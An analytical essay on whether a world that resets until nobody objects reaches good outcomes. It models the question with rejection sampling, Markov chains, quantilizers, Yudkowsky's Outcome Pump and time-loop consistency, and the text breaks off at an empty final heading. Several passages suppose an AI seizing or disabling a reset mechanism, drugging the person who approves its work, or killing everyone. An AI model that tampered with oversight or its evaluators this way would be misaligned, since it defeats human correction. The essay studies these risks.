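# Does trial and error with resets lead to outcomes people prefer?

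## The question and where it comes from

Trial and error with resets is a thought experiment about a world that runs forward from a fixed starting point. Whenever someone in it is dissatisfied enough to ask for a restart, the world returns to that point and history runs again, probably differently. This repeats until there is a history in which nobody asks. The question is what that history would be like. The people in it might have what they want, or they might merely have stopped asking.

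A similar, older idea is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that restarts time until a stated condition holds. In trial and error with resets, the people living through each history judge it as they go, and nobody states a condition in advance.

A participant in an online discussion about artificial intelligence (AI) proposed the conjecture in 2022. The discussion was about the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI far more capable than people that still does what people would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher deeply pessimistic about solving it in practice, had claimed there that he and some others could solve it if they could relive the same stretch of time repeatedly, like the hero of the film *Groundhog Day*. After about five repetitions, he argued, even an overly hopeful researcher would lose his optimism, and could then test his ideas, watch them fail and correct them,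 because the failures would no longer be fatal. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *AGI Ruin*, where he says that none of the difficulties is impossible to overcome given a century and unlimited retries.

The conjecture was part of a sceptical reply to that claim. Its author wrote the reply on a sleepless night and called it free association. The conjecture rests on a hunch and a list of worries, with no model or proof, so it should be read as a hypothesis to test.

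### From one resetter to everyone

The reply begins with a single person whose death restarts the world and who remembers what happened. An AI that kills everybody also kills this person, so each catastrophe, with its roughly eight billion deaths, sends them back knowing something about what went wrong. The commenter conceded that patient correction can go surprisingly far, and mentioned a friend who had written a version of a common text-search program together with a mathematical proof that it works. The problem is that any AI that keeps this one person alive ends the loop, whatever condition the person is in and whatever has happened to everyone else.

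If the person can instead reset at will and the AI cannot prevent it, survival alone no longer ends the loop, at least while the person can still think and act. The loop now ends in a universe that this one person considers a success, whatever anyone else thinks of it. The commenter expected the rest of that universe to be paperclips, a stock image in the field for matter that an AI has turned into something worthless.

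So the reply gives everyone the power to reset. Anyone whose life is worse than a restart can ask for one, and after very many loops the world might arrive at a history in which every person prefers their life to a reset. The commenter saw that the bug reports would then stop being informative. A lone resetter knows why they reset, but when any of eight billion people may have done it, for reasons ranging from the end of civilisation to a broken engagement, the restart gives almost no guidance about what to change.

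The one-person loop therefore works by learning, whereas the loop for everyone works mostly by waiting for a lucky history. As a rough illustration, suppose a good outcome depends on thirty yes-or-no choices, each with a 50% chance of coming out right. If every failed history reveals one wrong choice, and the resetter can remember it and correct it separately, then at most thirty histories fail. If a failed history reveals nothing, the expected number of attempts is 2³⁰, or about a billion. Real choices are neither independent nor so easy to separate, but uninformative resets still create a gap of this general kind.

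The proposal to give everyone the power of death or reset at will is also ambiguous. The more workable reading is that people reset by choice, and dying is either an ordinary event or a separate way out for the person who dies. The other reading is that anybody's death restarts the world, as the single person's death did before. About 60 million people die each year, or nearly two every second, so a world that started from the present would then last about half a second before the next restart.

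The last part of the conjecture is about what happens after the resets stop. One easy way to stop people from asking for a reset is wireheading, which means getting the feeling of satisfaction directly, without the things that normally cause it. If the resets continue only until people stop asking for them, the result may well include a lot of wireheading. The commenter accepted this, and wondered whether the world could still get from there to something like heaven without anyone asking for a reset along the way.

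### The worries that came with it

The commenter's main worry about the version for everyone was that human desires might be incompatible, so that somebody would always press the button and the world would loop forever. The commenter suspected that the finite number of possible worlds might rule this out, but was uneasy about Arrow's theorem. This result in social choice theory shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

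The commenter also worried about complexity. Even if a good outcome exists, bringing it about may take more knowledge than one human mind can carry back to the start. The commenter compared this to playing chess against God, at first doubting that unlimited rematches would help a weak player against an opponent who never errs. The commenter then conceded that they might, because the player could slowly build a table of the correct move in every position and so secure at least a draw, unless the rules make the player's side a forced loss. But the table would be enormous, and the player would need somewhere to store it. This problem mainly affects a resetter who learns. A crowd that stumbles on a good history need not understand it, though it may have to wait an absurdly long time.

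An AI might also gain control of the button and decide for itself which histories continue. The process would then settle on whatever history the AI chose not to reset, and human dissatisfaction would no longer affect the outcome. This goes further than the AI that keeps one person alive, which only satisfies a badly chosen rule.

The remaining worry was about the resetter's own character. The commenter admitted to being lazy and selfish, and expected to spend a long time in a private paradise before guilt prompted a reset. They would return as a four-year-old with plans, to an ordinary world that might by then seem unbearable. They would be tempted to rebuild the paradise as fast as possible and stay longer the second time. If that happened, resets would become rarer because the person was less willing to leave, even though the histories were no better.

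In a related discussion, someone objected that the question is pointless because everyone agrees that no reset button exists. One reply was that imagining the button helps separate how to give an AI a goal from which goal to give it, two problems that are easy to confuse. Retries would plainly help an engineer with the first problem, but the second might remain very hard even with plenty of retries. That seems a fair defence, because if unlimited retries would not by themselves produce a good world, then some of the difficulty comes from something other than a lack of retries.

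### A supper with three chairs

A small example can illustrate the terms. Ana, Ben and Carl sit down to supper at a table with three chairs, one by the window, one in the middle and one by a draughty door. They draw lots for the chairs, and if anyone objects, all three stand up and draw again. A run begins with the draw and ends when somebody objects or, if nobody does, when the meal ends. A reset returns everyone to the starting point, standing, with the lots back in the hat. The accepted outcome is the seating that lasts until the end of the meal.

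There are six possible seatings. Suppose Ana and Carl dislike the draught, Ben dislikes the glare from the window, and nobody minds anything else. Then nobody objects if Ben sits by the door, which happens in two of the six seatings. Each draw has a one-in-three chance of producing one of them, so the friends need three draws on average. The chance that ten draws all fail is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent.

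An unhappy guest may take a while to speak up. Suppose an unhappy seating has a 50% chance of drawing an objection each minute. This chance per unit of time is the seating's reset rate. The two good seatings have a reset rate of zero. An unhappy seating lasts two minutes on average, and on average two draws fail before one succeeds, so the friends can expect about four minutes of discomfort in all.

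Mathematicians would call this supper a Markov chain, a process that moves between states by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. The supper has seven states, one with the three friends standing and one for each of the six seatings. From standing, the friends move to each seating with probability 1/6. From an unhappy seating, they return to standing with probability 1/2 each minute and otherwise stay seated. The two good seatings are absorbing states, which the process never leaves.

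The description works because earlier draws don't influence later ones. If Ana felt the draught and secretly marked that chair's lot to avoid it, the chances would depend on the past. Counting Ana's knowledge as part of the state could restore the Markov property, but the table of states would grow, and it would become very large if people remembered previous runs.

If Ben also dislikes the door, each of the six seatings puts somebody in the draught, and the friends draw lots forever. So having finitely many states is not enough to answer the worry about incompatible desires. There must also be at least one state that nobody will reset, and the process must have some chance of reaching it. The failure here has little to do with Arrow's theorem, because the friends all agree about the draught and there is simply one comfortable chair too few.

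### Stopping, preferring and endorsing

The conjecture that the world keeps trying until people are satisfied combines three claims: the resets do stop, people prefer the outcome at which the resets stop to another reset, and people would endorse that outcome if they thought about it properly.

Stopping is a fact about the process alone, so an observer could record it without knowing what anyone wants. If Ana draws the chair by the door and falls asleep, nobody objects and the supper goes on, but that doesn't show that Ana likes the draught. The process could also stop because people are too polite to object, or because an AI has quietly disconnected the button.

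To prefer an outcome is to compare it with an alternative, which here is a reset whose result is uncertain. Suppose Ana values the window chair at 10, the middle chair at 6 and the door chair at 0. If she must accept whatever comes next, a fresh draw is worth about 5.3 to her on average. She would therefore rather keep the middle chair than redraw, although she would be happier at the window. If she could redraw as often as she liked without penalty, and the others had no say, she would keep redrawing until she got the window chair. Her preference therefore depends a good deal on what she expects a reset to bring. Similarly, people who believe that most possible histories of the world are dreadful may sincerely prefer a rather bad one to a reset, so a life that someone prefers to a reset is not necessarily a good life.

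Endorsement is a stricter standard because it means approval by a person who is informed, able to reflect and able to object. Suppose that Ana stays awake in the draughty chair but drinks enough wine not to notice the cold. She is content and would firmly refuse a new draw. The next morning she has a stiff neck and has changed her mind. Her felt satisfaction, meaning how content she was at the moment from whatever cause, was high throughout the meal, but it would have been a poor guide to her considered view. Wireheading is like the wine but much more thorough, and its effect doesn't wear off, so the person never gets to reconsider.

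The process also might not stop at an outcome everyone would endorse. The friends might draw a seating that all three would approve on reflection, and Carl might still lose his temper over the soup and demand a new draw. When everyone has a reset button, this kind of process can discard good histories as well as bad ones, sometimes on a whim.

The hope of a path onward adds a complication, because by definition nothing leaves an absorbing state. In the supper as described, the friends change chairs only by drawing lots, so a reset rate of zero fixes the seating for good. If they could also change chairs by agreement during the meal, the seating could change without a reset. Ana and Carl could swap the window and middle chairs without troubling anyone. That swap would be a non-resetting path, which is a sequence of changes during which nobody triggers a reset. If Carl had to stand in the draught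 for a minute while Ana moved, there would be an even chance of a complaint, which would send everybody back to drawing lots. In a whole world, the corresponding change might take generations, and everyone alive in the meantime would be able to trigger a reset.

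## What repeated resetting selects

The simplest case is when nobody remembers earlier runs. Every run is then a fresh draw from the same possible histories, like the lots at the supper. Outcome i has a prior chance pᵢ of coming up in any single run, and rᵢ is the chance that somebody resets the world when it does. We first assume that people give one verdict on each run, and that a run nobody resets continues for good.

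A single run produces outcome i and keeps it with probability pᵢ(1 − rᵢ). Adding this up over all outcomes gives A, the chance that a run produces something people keep:

A = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

The process could settle on outcome i in the first run, or in the second run after one reset, or in the third after two, and so on. Each extra reset multiplies the probability by (1 − A), so the total is pᵢ(1 − rᵢ) times the series 1 + (1 − A) + (1 − A)² + …, which adds up to 1/A. Therefore

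chance that i is the accepted outcome = pᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / A

The expected number of runs, counting the last one, is also 1/A. In the supper example, A was 1/3, and the chance of each of the two comfortable seatings rose from 1/6 to 1/2. If A is zero, the resets never stop and the formula is undefined. Statisticians use the same procedure, called rejection sampling, when they want samples from a distribution they can't sample directly but can draw from an easier one.

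### A filter on the prior

The formula gives the odds between any two outcomes i and j as (pᵢ/pⱼ) × (1 − rᵢ)/(1 − rⱼ). If nobody resets either of them, the second factor is 1 and the odds are the same as in a single run. Resetting therefore filters out outcomes people reject, but it doesn't make a wonderful history more likely relative to a tolerable one unless people reset the tolerable one more often. Without memory, the process can't compare runs to find the best history.

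Resetting can make an outcome at most 1/A times as likely as it was in a single run, because 1 − rᵢ is at most 1. Since 1/A is also the average number of runs, a process that takes a hundred runs on average can make a good history at most a hundred times as likely.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a kind of AI with a similar limit, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises how it works. The AI starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by how well it predicts they will serve its goal, then picks one at random from the top slice. An ordinary maximiser would pick the top action, which may rank first only because the stated goal left something out. Taylor proved that the expected harm of picking from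 the top 10% is at most ten times that of picking from the base distribution, and for the top 1% at most a hundred times, because no action becomes more than ten or a hundred times as likely. The same argument shows that, with resets, the accepted outcome does on average at most 1/A times as much harm as a single run.

Taylor also proved, in a theorem restated in the forum post *when to use quantilization*, that quantilizing scores highest on the stated goal among all strategies with the same cap on how much likelier any action may become. So a process of resets without memory that averages N runs can do no better than a random draw from the best 1/N of histories. It does that well only if people reset exactly the histories outside the best 1/N. If the process also keeps histories for some other reason, for instance because everyone in them is unconscious, it does worse than it could with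 the same average number of runs.

Resetting lacks some of a quantilizer's safeguards. The designer of a quantilizer chooses the size of the slice and can choose a base distribution of fairly ordinary actions. With resetting, nobody chooses A, which depends on how much people will put up with, and the prior contains every history that could follow from the starting point, including extinction. If people are hard to please, A is tiny and a cap of 1/A protects them from very little. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility, which could well be true of entire histories of the world.

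The cap also works in only one direction, because an outcome that somebody always resets disappears, however good it was. *When to use quantilization* describes a corresponding problem for AI. Taylor's guarantee assumes that the effects missing from the stated goal are all harms. If they might be unlimited benefits or unlimited harms, the only strategy that still has a guarantee is to imitate the base distribution exactly. In a world with resets, that would mean keeping whatever the first run produced.

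### Three kinds of accepted world

Suppose each run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a good world and a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a wireheaded one, whose contented inhabitants never ask for a reset. There is also a one-in-100 chance that nobody can press the reset button, because everyone is dead, unconscious or locked away from it. Somebody resets all the remaining runs. The numbers are invented, but it seems plausible that a good world is the rarest of the three outcomes.

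A is then 0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001, or 0.010101, and the process takes about 99 runs. The table gives this case and two stricter ones.

| Which worlds return to the start | Good | Wireheaded | Nobody can press | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those where somebody presses | 0.01% | 1% | 99% | 99 |
| Also those where nobody can press | 1% | 99% | 0% | 9,900 |
| Also the wireheaded ones | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1,000,000 |

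Resetting the incapacitated worlds makes both the good world and the wireheaded world a hundred times more likely, so the wireheaded world is still a hundred times more common than the good one. Only a rule that distinguishes between these two can change their relative odds. The number of runs also varies widely around its average. When the average is 99 runs, the process has about a 37% chance of taking longer than that and about a 5% chance of taking more than 295.

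The bottom row holds only if people reset every history except the good world. If they miss one unwanted history in a thousand, perhaps because everyone thought somebody else would press, the process ends after about 1,000 runs instead of a million, and the good world is the accepted outcome only 0.1% of the time. For the good world to have even odds, the rate of missed resets can be no higher than the good world's prior chance, which here is about one in a million.

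A broken button has the same effect as a missed reset. If the button fails once in 100,000 runs and people otherwise keep only the good world, the process stops because of a broken button about ten times as often as it stops at the good world.

Resetting good worlds by mistake does less harm than failing to reset bad ones. If people reset half of all good worlds on a whim but still reset every bad one, they are still certain to end up in a good world, though the wait doubles to two million runs. If they never reset wireheaded worlds, resetting half of the good ones lowers the chance of ending up in a good world from about 1% to about 0.5%.

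A strict filter also raises the chance of any outcome that nobody thought to exclude. For example, a world that looks good to everyone in it but is worthless might have a prior chance of one in 100 million. If the process takes 99 runs, the chance of accepting this world is about one in a million. If it takes a million runs, the chance is about 1%. That may be an acceptable risk for making the good world nearly certain, but it depends on how many such worthless worlds there are, and resetting provides no information about that number.

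### When people can change their minds later

So far a single verdict has settled everything, but people who are happy with a world today may ask for a reset in ten years. Write λᵢ for the reset rate of surviving state i, counted per year. If the rate is constant, the state lasts 1/λᵢ years on average. Over a long sequence of runs, state i comes up in proportion to pᵢ and lasts 1/λᵢ years each time, so the world's time divides among the states in proportion to pᵢ/λᵢ. (This ignores the time spent in runs that fail the first verdict.)

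A state can therefore make up for being rare by lasting longer. Suppose the wireheaded world is still a hundred times more common than the good one, but wireheading wears off after a year on average, while a good world lasts 1,000 years. The weights are then 100 for wireheading and 1,000 for the good world, so the good world takes up about 91% of the time. If it lasted only 100 years, the two would take up equal shares.

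If only one state has a reset rate of zero, the world eventually enters it and never leaves. If several do, the chance that the world ends in each one is proportional to that state's prior chance, as in the one-verdict case.

This can go badly even when the prior favors good worlds. Suppose that good worlds come up 99 times as often as wireheaded ones. The people in the good worlds are free and thoughtful, and about once in 1,000 years one of them becomes dissatisfied and presses the button, while wireheads never press it. The expected result is 99 good periods, or 99,000 good years, followed by permanent wireheading. With the original odds of a hundred to one against the good world, the expected total is only ten good years.

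The result reverses if the wireheading wears off and the good world lasts. Suppose a wireheaded world lasts 10,000 years on average before someone recovers and asks for a reset, and nobody ever resets a good world. If each reset is a hundred times as likely to produce a wireheaded world as a good one, the world goes through about a hundred wireheaded periods, totaling about a million years, and then stays good.

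Which of these happens depends on very small probabilities. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) gives an example with two Markov chains, each with two states. In one chain, the first state is permanent and the second changes to the first with a tiny probability ε at each step. In the other chain, the roles are reversed. As ε shrinks, the two chains become almost identical to each other and to a chain in which nothing changes, but one still always ends in the first state and the other in the second.

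So it would be hard to predict the final state of a resetting world by watching it. A thousand years without a reset would be almost equally likely at a reset rate of zero or one in a million per year, but the long-run results could be completely different. In work on stochastic stability, game theorists have studied the related problem of where a process spends its time as random mistakes become very rare.

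Free people seem to be at a disadvantage because people who can object may eventually do so. But the model assumes that the rates never change, and its eventual outcome can take a very long time to arrive. Someone who cares about the next 10,000 years might reasonably prefer the world with 99,000 good years ahead of it to one where people are wireheaded for the first million years.

### Three readings of a reset

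The formulas don't specify what happens to a run when somebody resets it. On the most literal reading, people live through each failed run before the world goes back to the start. The average of a million runs in the table then refers to real histories, and any suffering in them really occurred.

Another reading is postselection, which means considering all possible histories and keeping only those that meet a condition. Here, histories that end in a reset never happen. The fictional Outcome Pump works this way, since physicists in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explain that any future containing a reset is inconsistent. The odds in the one-verdict case don't change, because pᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/A is the probability of outcome i given that nobody resets. There are no failed runs to count, so 1/A instead measures how improbable the condition was. If nobody remembers earlier runs, people in the accepted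 world can't tell which of the two readings is true.

The two readings give very different answers when people can change their minds later. Suppose again that good worlds are 99 times as common as wireheaded ones and last 1,000 years on average. If the runs happen one after another, the world has about a 90% chance of being good after 10,000 years, though people will probably have reset it several times by then. Now suppose we postselect on 10,000 years without any reset. A good world lasts that long with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, while a wireheaded world always does, so the good world's share is less than half of one per cent. Under postselection, people who would have changed their minds in the year 9,000 never exist, so the good years they would have had before then are lost too.

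A self-consistent time loop is different again. A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that leads back into its own past, and nobody knows whether any exist. Aaronson and Watrous use a rule proposed by the physicist David Deutsch in 1991, which requires whatever comes out of the loop to match what went in. The loop must therefore contain a fixed point, a state that going around the loop leaves unchanged. A definite state of this kind may not exist. For example, if you are born, you go back and kill your grandfather, so you are not born, so he survives and you are born. But Deutsch's rule also allows a probability distribution over states, and every Markov chain with finitely many states has a distribution that it leaves unchanged. In the grandfather case, that distribution gives you a probability of 1/2 of being born.

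A loop like this could find a solution without trying the possibilities one by one. Aaronson and Watrous describe a machine that receives a number and returns it unchanged if it solves some problem. Otherwise the machine adds one, going back to zero after the largest number. If the output travels back in time to become the input, and at least one solution exists, the only consistent possibility is that the number was a solution from the start.

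Sending a whole history round the loop puts resets into the same form. The history comes out unchanged unless someone resets it, in which case a fresh draw replaces it. If every outcome i has a nonzero chance rᵢ of being reset, exactly one distribution is consistent, and it weights outcome i in proportion to pᵢ/rᵢ. This is the long-run formula, except that rᵢ is now the chance of a reset per trip round the loop instead of per year.

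If some outcomes are never reset, all the probability falls on them, but consistency doesn't determine how it is divided, and the prior no longer matters. The good world could be a hundred times as likely as the wireheaded world, or the reverse, or either could be certain. Aaronson and Watrous construct a fixed point by picking a starting state, applying the loop's rule repeatedly, and averaging over longer and longer stretches. When there are many fixed points, the result depends on the starting state. Starting from an ordinary draw gives the same odds as serial runs, so serial repetition corresponds to one consistent loop among many.

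The readings also give different results for the supper where somebody always minds the seating. In the series reading, the friends draw lots forever. Postselection gives no answer, because no seating meets the condition. Deutsch's rule assigns a probability of 1/6 to each of the six uncomfortable seatings, so a loop can be consistent even if it contains no outcome that anyone would keep.

Consistency can produce something unwanted, as a fictional example shows. In *Chapter 14* of Yudkowsky's (2015) Harry Potter story *The Methods of Rationality*, Harry receives a Time-Turner, which can take its wearer back up to six hours. His teacher assures him that nobody can change the past with it. In a later episode, Harry tries to use it to find the two prime factors of 181,429. He expects to find a paper from his future self. He plans to send back "101 x 101" if the paper is blank, the same two numbers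 if their product is right, and the next pair on his list if it is wrong. He reasons that the only stable loop is one in which the paper already contains the answer. Instead, the paper says "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in shaky handwriting. Frightened, he copies the words in the same shaky handwriting and sends them back.

Harry's rule didn't cover a paper with a warning on it, and a warning alarming enough to make him abandon the rule was also a stable loop. If the loop had instead repeated serially, starting from a blank paper and going through the pairs in order, Harry would have stopped at 397 × 457, the 66,631st pair on his list. A reader, Jon Garcia, had proposed in the comments that the story's time loops repeat until they settle down. He conceded that the experiment should then have ended with the factors, and suggested that some force in the story had steered Harry towards the warning.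 The episode is fictional and proves nothing about physics, but the logic is sound. A self-consistent loop can settle on a state that persists because of its effect on the person applying the test, which is much the same reason a wireheaded world persists.

Some stable loops could never have come about by repetition. The essay *Timecrimes* discusses a 2007 Spanish film of that name, in which a man flees from a bandaged attacker, hides in a laboratory machine that sends him back a few hours, and becomes the attacker. Each event follows from the others, but no first run could have started the sequence, because without the attacker the man would have stayed at home. The essay also considers why this loop occurs and not another, and suggests that one consistent loop might be selected at random, or that each might occur in rough proportion to its likelihood. Either suggestion would bring back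 something like a prior, though consistency alone requires neither.

The conjecture about trial and error fits the serial reading best, since its author imagined people living through each history and then starting again. On that reading, each run must have a positive chance of reaching a good world from the starting point by ordinary steps. It isn't enough that such a world would sustain itself once it existed.

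## Choosing the condition that triggers a reset

So far the world has reset when somebody pressed a button, but the trigger could be anything a machine can detect. Yudkowsky's 2007 Outcome Pump is the best-known illustration of how badly the choice of trigger can go.

### The Outcome Pump

The pump resets time until a stated condition holds, so if you connect it to a coin, specify heads and toss, you will see heads. You can also give each outcome its own reset probability. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails turns even odds into 99 to 1 in favour of tails. This follows from the selection formula, since the pump keeps heads 1% of the time and tails 99%.

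Graded probabilities also let the user ask for as much of something as possible without knowing how much there is. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that dispenses money, with a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. A $100 payout is then ten times as likely to avoid a reset as a $10 one. But the outcome also depends on how often the machine pays each sum. If it pays $100 a hundredth as often as $10, the pump will still deliver $10 ten times as often as $100. A user who wants the larger sum reliably has to make the reset probability fall more steeply as the payout rises, and a steep enough function favours extreme outcomes however rare they are.

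In the story, a fire has trapped your elderly mother in a building, and you can't go in because you use a wheelchair. The pump can't process English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. You hold up a photograph of your mother so that the pump can locate her, and you set the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air, moving it away from the centre so fast that a reset becomes very unlikely.

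The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain, so you should almost never find yourself in a future that you regret enough to press it. But the button only removes futures in which someone presses it. If a burning beam falls and kills you as you reach for the button, it doesn't trigger a reset. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in a world where nobody can press it.

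*Value is Complex and Fragile* retells the Outcome Pump story with a Regret Button that works. You press it after the explosion, time rolls back, and you try again with a more careful wish. This makes the pump a serial process, in which the disaster really happens and someone remembers it. It also works only if the beam misses you, since you have to be able to press the button.

Yudkowsky doubts that wording wishes more carefully would help much. If you rule out explosions, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. If you require her to live, she may still be badly burned or traumatised, or the family dog may die fetching a fireman. An online group called the Open-Source Wish Project tried to draft wishes without loopholes, and its wish for immortality even specified how fast the wisher's injuries should heal. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes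 all of human morality, because you can't tell in advance which of your values the pump will put at risk when it grants the wish.

In May 2024 he added a note to the essay because people were citing it as evidence that he had expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble understanding human values. He says the essay doesn't claim this and points out that its central device isn't an AI. The essay is about algorithmic complexity, which here means how much information it takes to specify what people value. An AI might have all of that information and still have different goals, so somebody would also have to get the information into its goals. In the comments he guesses that the amount is more than a hundred bits and less than a billion, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He uses 13,333 bits as an example and adds that the essay doesn't address how hard it would be to put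 them in, so it doesn't rule out people simply typing in 13,333 answers.

In a resetting world, the reset condition takes the place of the AI's goals. People and machines in that world may know exactly what is wrong with it, but their knowledge makes no difference unless it affects whether the world resets.

### Fifty years of retries

In 2023 Yudkowsky told the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that people could work out how to align an AI if they had 50 years and unlimited retries. In the *Full Transcript* of the episode, he imagines a first team of optimists destroying the world, after which everyone concludes that the problem is harder than it looked. The next team tries something cleverer and destroys the world again, and people start to ask what went wrong. He compares this with the history of AI research, in which problems that the founders hoped to make substantial progress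 on in one summer took about 70 years.

A February 2023 forum post objected that this was just the Outcome Pump with people inside it. Its author asked what would trigger each retry and considered several answers.

The simplest option is to reset the world every fifty years regardless of what happens. The author expected most runs to end with a superintelligent AI killing everyone. Now and then a nuclear war might prevent the AI from being built, and very rarely people might build an AI that was slightly aligned or slightly misaligned, with results that could be wonderful or horrific. All of these runs would end after fifty years, unless an AI noticed the reset mechanism and disabled it.

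Every run returns to the start except one in which an AI disables the reset mechanism. Even if the chance of that is tiny in each run, the world will eventually settle in such a run. So a reset that is meant to be unconditional selects for AIs that can tamper with it. The author avoided this by placing the mechanism outside the universe, where it can detect events but nothing can touch it.

The next candidate was to reset if more than a billion people die against their will on any one day. The author guessed that most surviving universes would then contain a plague that took a few years to kill everyone. If eight billion people died over three years, the daily toll would be about seven million, less than a hundredth of the limit. A lower limit could rule out such a plague, but it wouldn't prevent every form of extinction. About 160,000 people die on an ordinary day, so the limit has to be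 higher than that. Even with a limit of half a million, humanity could die out within about a century if people stopped having children and everyone died of old age.

Yudkowsky also considered a reset whenever he himself was unhappy about something. The surviving universes would then be those in which he died too quickly to register his unhappiness. This outcome doesn't require an AI. Suppose, generously, that a man is unhappy about something on only one day in a thousand. His chance of going fifty years without being unhappy is about one in 86 million. Suppose he also has a one-in-ten-million chance each night of dying in his sleep without noticing. The chance that this happens before he is first unhappy is about one in 10,000. The process is therefore more than 8,000 times as likely to settle on his unnoticed death as on fifty contented years.

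The post concluded that anyone who can say what the reset condition should be has already solved the hard part of alignment. The remaining steps are to state the condition formally, give it to an AI as a goal, and keep that goal stable while the AI improves itself. The author thought a very bright and careful team might barely manage these steps in fifty years.

### Describing a good outcome and recognising one

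The examples show only that some crude conditions fail, and the conclusion claims more than that. A condition can refer to somebody who will recognise a good outcome instead of describing one. At the supper, Ana can tell whether she is comfortable without knowing how to specify a comfortable chair. The post's author came close to granting this in the comments. The author thought that two thousand years of asking what is good had produced no sensible answer, but could often say which of two scenarios was preferable, and other people often agreed.

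Matthew Barnett makes a more general version of this argument in the comments on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Suppose a function could take any state of the world and reliably return a number for how good it was. Human values would be just as complicated, but we would only need to get an AI to care about the function's output, and the function would be easy to point to. Barnett thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have brought such a function closer. He also argues that evaluating something tends to be easier than producing it. In the same way, "Ana approves" is a very short reset condition, because the information needed to specify Ana's values is already in her head.

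Yudkowsky replied that such a function has to exist physically somewhere. If it consists of a person pressing a button, an AI that investigates what controls the button will find that it can drug the person or build a robot to take over the button. Barnett was more optimistic that people could supervise an AI without losing control of it. In a resetting world, the problem arises even if no AI is trying to cheat. If a run happens to leave Ana drugged and approving, the process will keep it just as readily as a run she would approve of sober.

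Another commenter worried that human judgement may work well only on familiar options. Tastiness was once a fair guide to whether food was healthy, but manufacturers can now choose from a much larger range of foods, and the tastiest are often bad for us. Repeated resets would likewise present the judge with histories unlike any that people have lived through. Some of these could look excellent but lack something that nobody had needed to check for before.

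A judge also can't see what happens after the verdict. One reader of the essay imagined that your mother escapes through a door, and that ten years later the mayor dies because the open door doesn't stop an assassin's bullet. The same reader pointed out that we accept risks like this in every ordinary action. Resets without memory don't add to these risks if the hidden harm has no effect on the verdict, because such a harm is as common among the accepted runs as among all runs that looked equally good. They do add to the risk if the harm also makes the verdict more favourable, as with an addictive drug that feels marvellous for the first year.

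Recognising a good outcome therefore seems easier than describing one, and the post's conclusion is too strong. But the designer has to keep the judge alive, informed and unaltered in every run that the process might accept, which may be as hard as describing a good outcome.

### Engineers and genies

Most people who replied to the post thought it had misread Yudkowsky. One compared his retries to repairing a car engine, where you try one fix after another until the engine starts. In the same way, if an AI killed a million people, its builders would switch it off, change it and try again until it stopped killing people. Another suggested reading the fifty years as an estimate of how long alignment would take if trial and error were possible, so that its difficulty could be compared with that of other scientific problems. The author said this made perfect sense. The podcast supports these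 readings, because Yudkowsky talks about researchers learning from their failures and never mentions a machine that decides when to stop.

The author still objected that the engine method would produce an AI that repeatedly killed 999,999 people. That would follow if the engineers had committed to a limit of a million deaths and could never revise it. Real engineers would be horrified by 999,999 deaths and would keep working. They can correct a test when they see what it misses, but a fixed reset condition prevents this. They also normally survive the failures of whatever they are testing, which they can't count on with an AI that can kill everyone.

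One commenter tried to restore both by imagining friendly aliens who would box every dangerous AI and replace it with a simulation of what it would have done. The author answered that this only moves the problem of friendliness from the AI to the aliens. That seems right, because any scheme of safe retries needs somebody who can recognize a failed try and is still there afterwards to report it.

A different objection is that the pump repeats until an outcome passes, so it should usually deliver the most common outcome that passes rather than search for loopholes. Yudkowsky instead treats it as a genie for which no wish is safe. A commenter on his essay argued that people get rescued from burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and throw them out, so only wishes with a very low prior probability are dangerous.

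Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the next twenty minutes your mother has a one-in-20 chance of a rescue that takes her more than 100 metres away, and a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion that throws her that far. You set the pump to accept any run in which she is more than 100 metres away after twenty minutes, and to reset the others with a probability of 99.9%. She is then rescued about 98% of the time. In nearly all the other cases she is still within 100 metres, and the explosion happens in about one in 51,000 uses of the pump.

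If you demand the same distance within five seconds, no rescuer can carry her that far, and an explosion is almost the only way to meet the condition. Suppose the chance of an explosion in those five seconds is one in 100 million. With a reset probability of 99.9999%, the pump still does nothing about 99% of the time, because one in a million ordinary failures isn't reset. With 99.99999999%, the explosion happens about 99% of the time. The wish therefore becomes deadly when the deadline is very short and the reset probability is extremely high.

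In the story, however, the pump increases the odds of greater distances without limit. Suppose a run becomes ten times as likely to survive for every ten metres between your mother and the centre of the building. A rescuer leaves her on the pavement at 30 metres, while the explosion throws her to 100 metres. The rescue was originally 50,000 times as likely as the explosion, but the extra 70 metres multiply the explosion's relative odds by ten million. The explosion is now 200 times as likely as the rescue, which a simple threshold would have prevented.

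*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. Such a pick is probably safe, but the paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

The pump's critics and defenders disagreed about how it would meet the condition. One participant argued that the pump would draw from the possibilities that physics allows, which may look nothing like what a person expects. Five minutes may be too short for chance to bring the fire brigade any earlier, so the most likely way to meet the condition might be a tiny change that sets off a chain reaction near the gas. Another thought the smallest effective change would more probably corrupt the pump's sensors, or alter the brain of a fireman or of your mother, who might then jump. In that case, the second participant said, the problem is less your wish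 than your having built a machine that samples from a bizarre distribution.

A world that restarts decades back has much more time to turn out differently, so it needs fewer unlikely events to produce a good history. But the argument from base rates is reassuring only if ordinary outcomes are tolerable. Rescues are more common than explosions, but the post's author believed that nearly every ordinary history ends with an AI killing everyone. If so, sampling faithfully from the prior is dangerous even without a genie.

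### Repairing the condition

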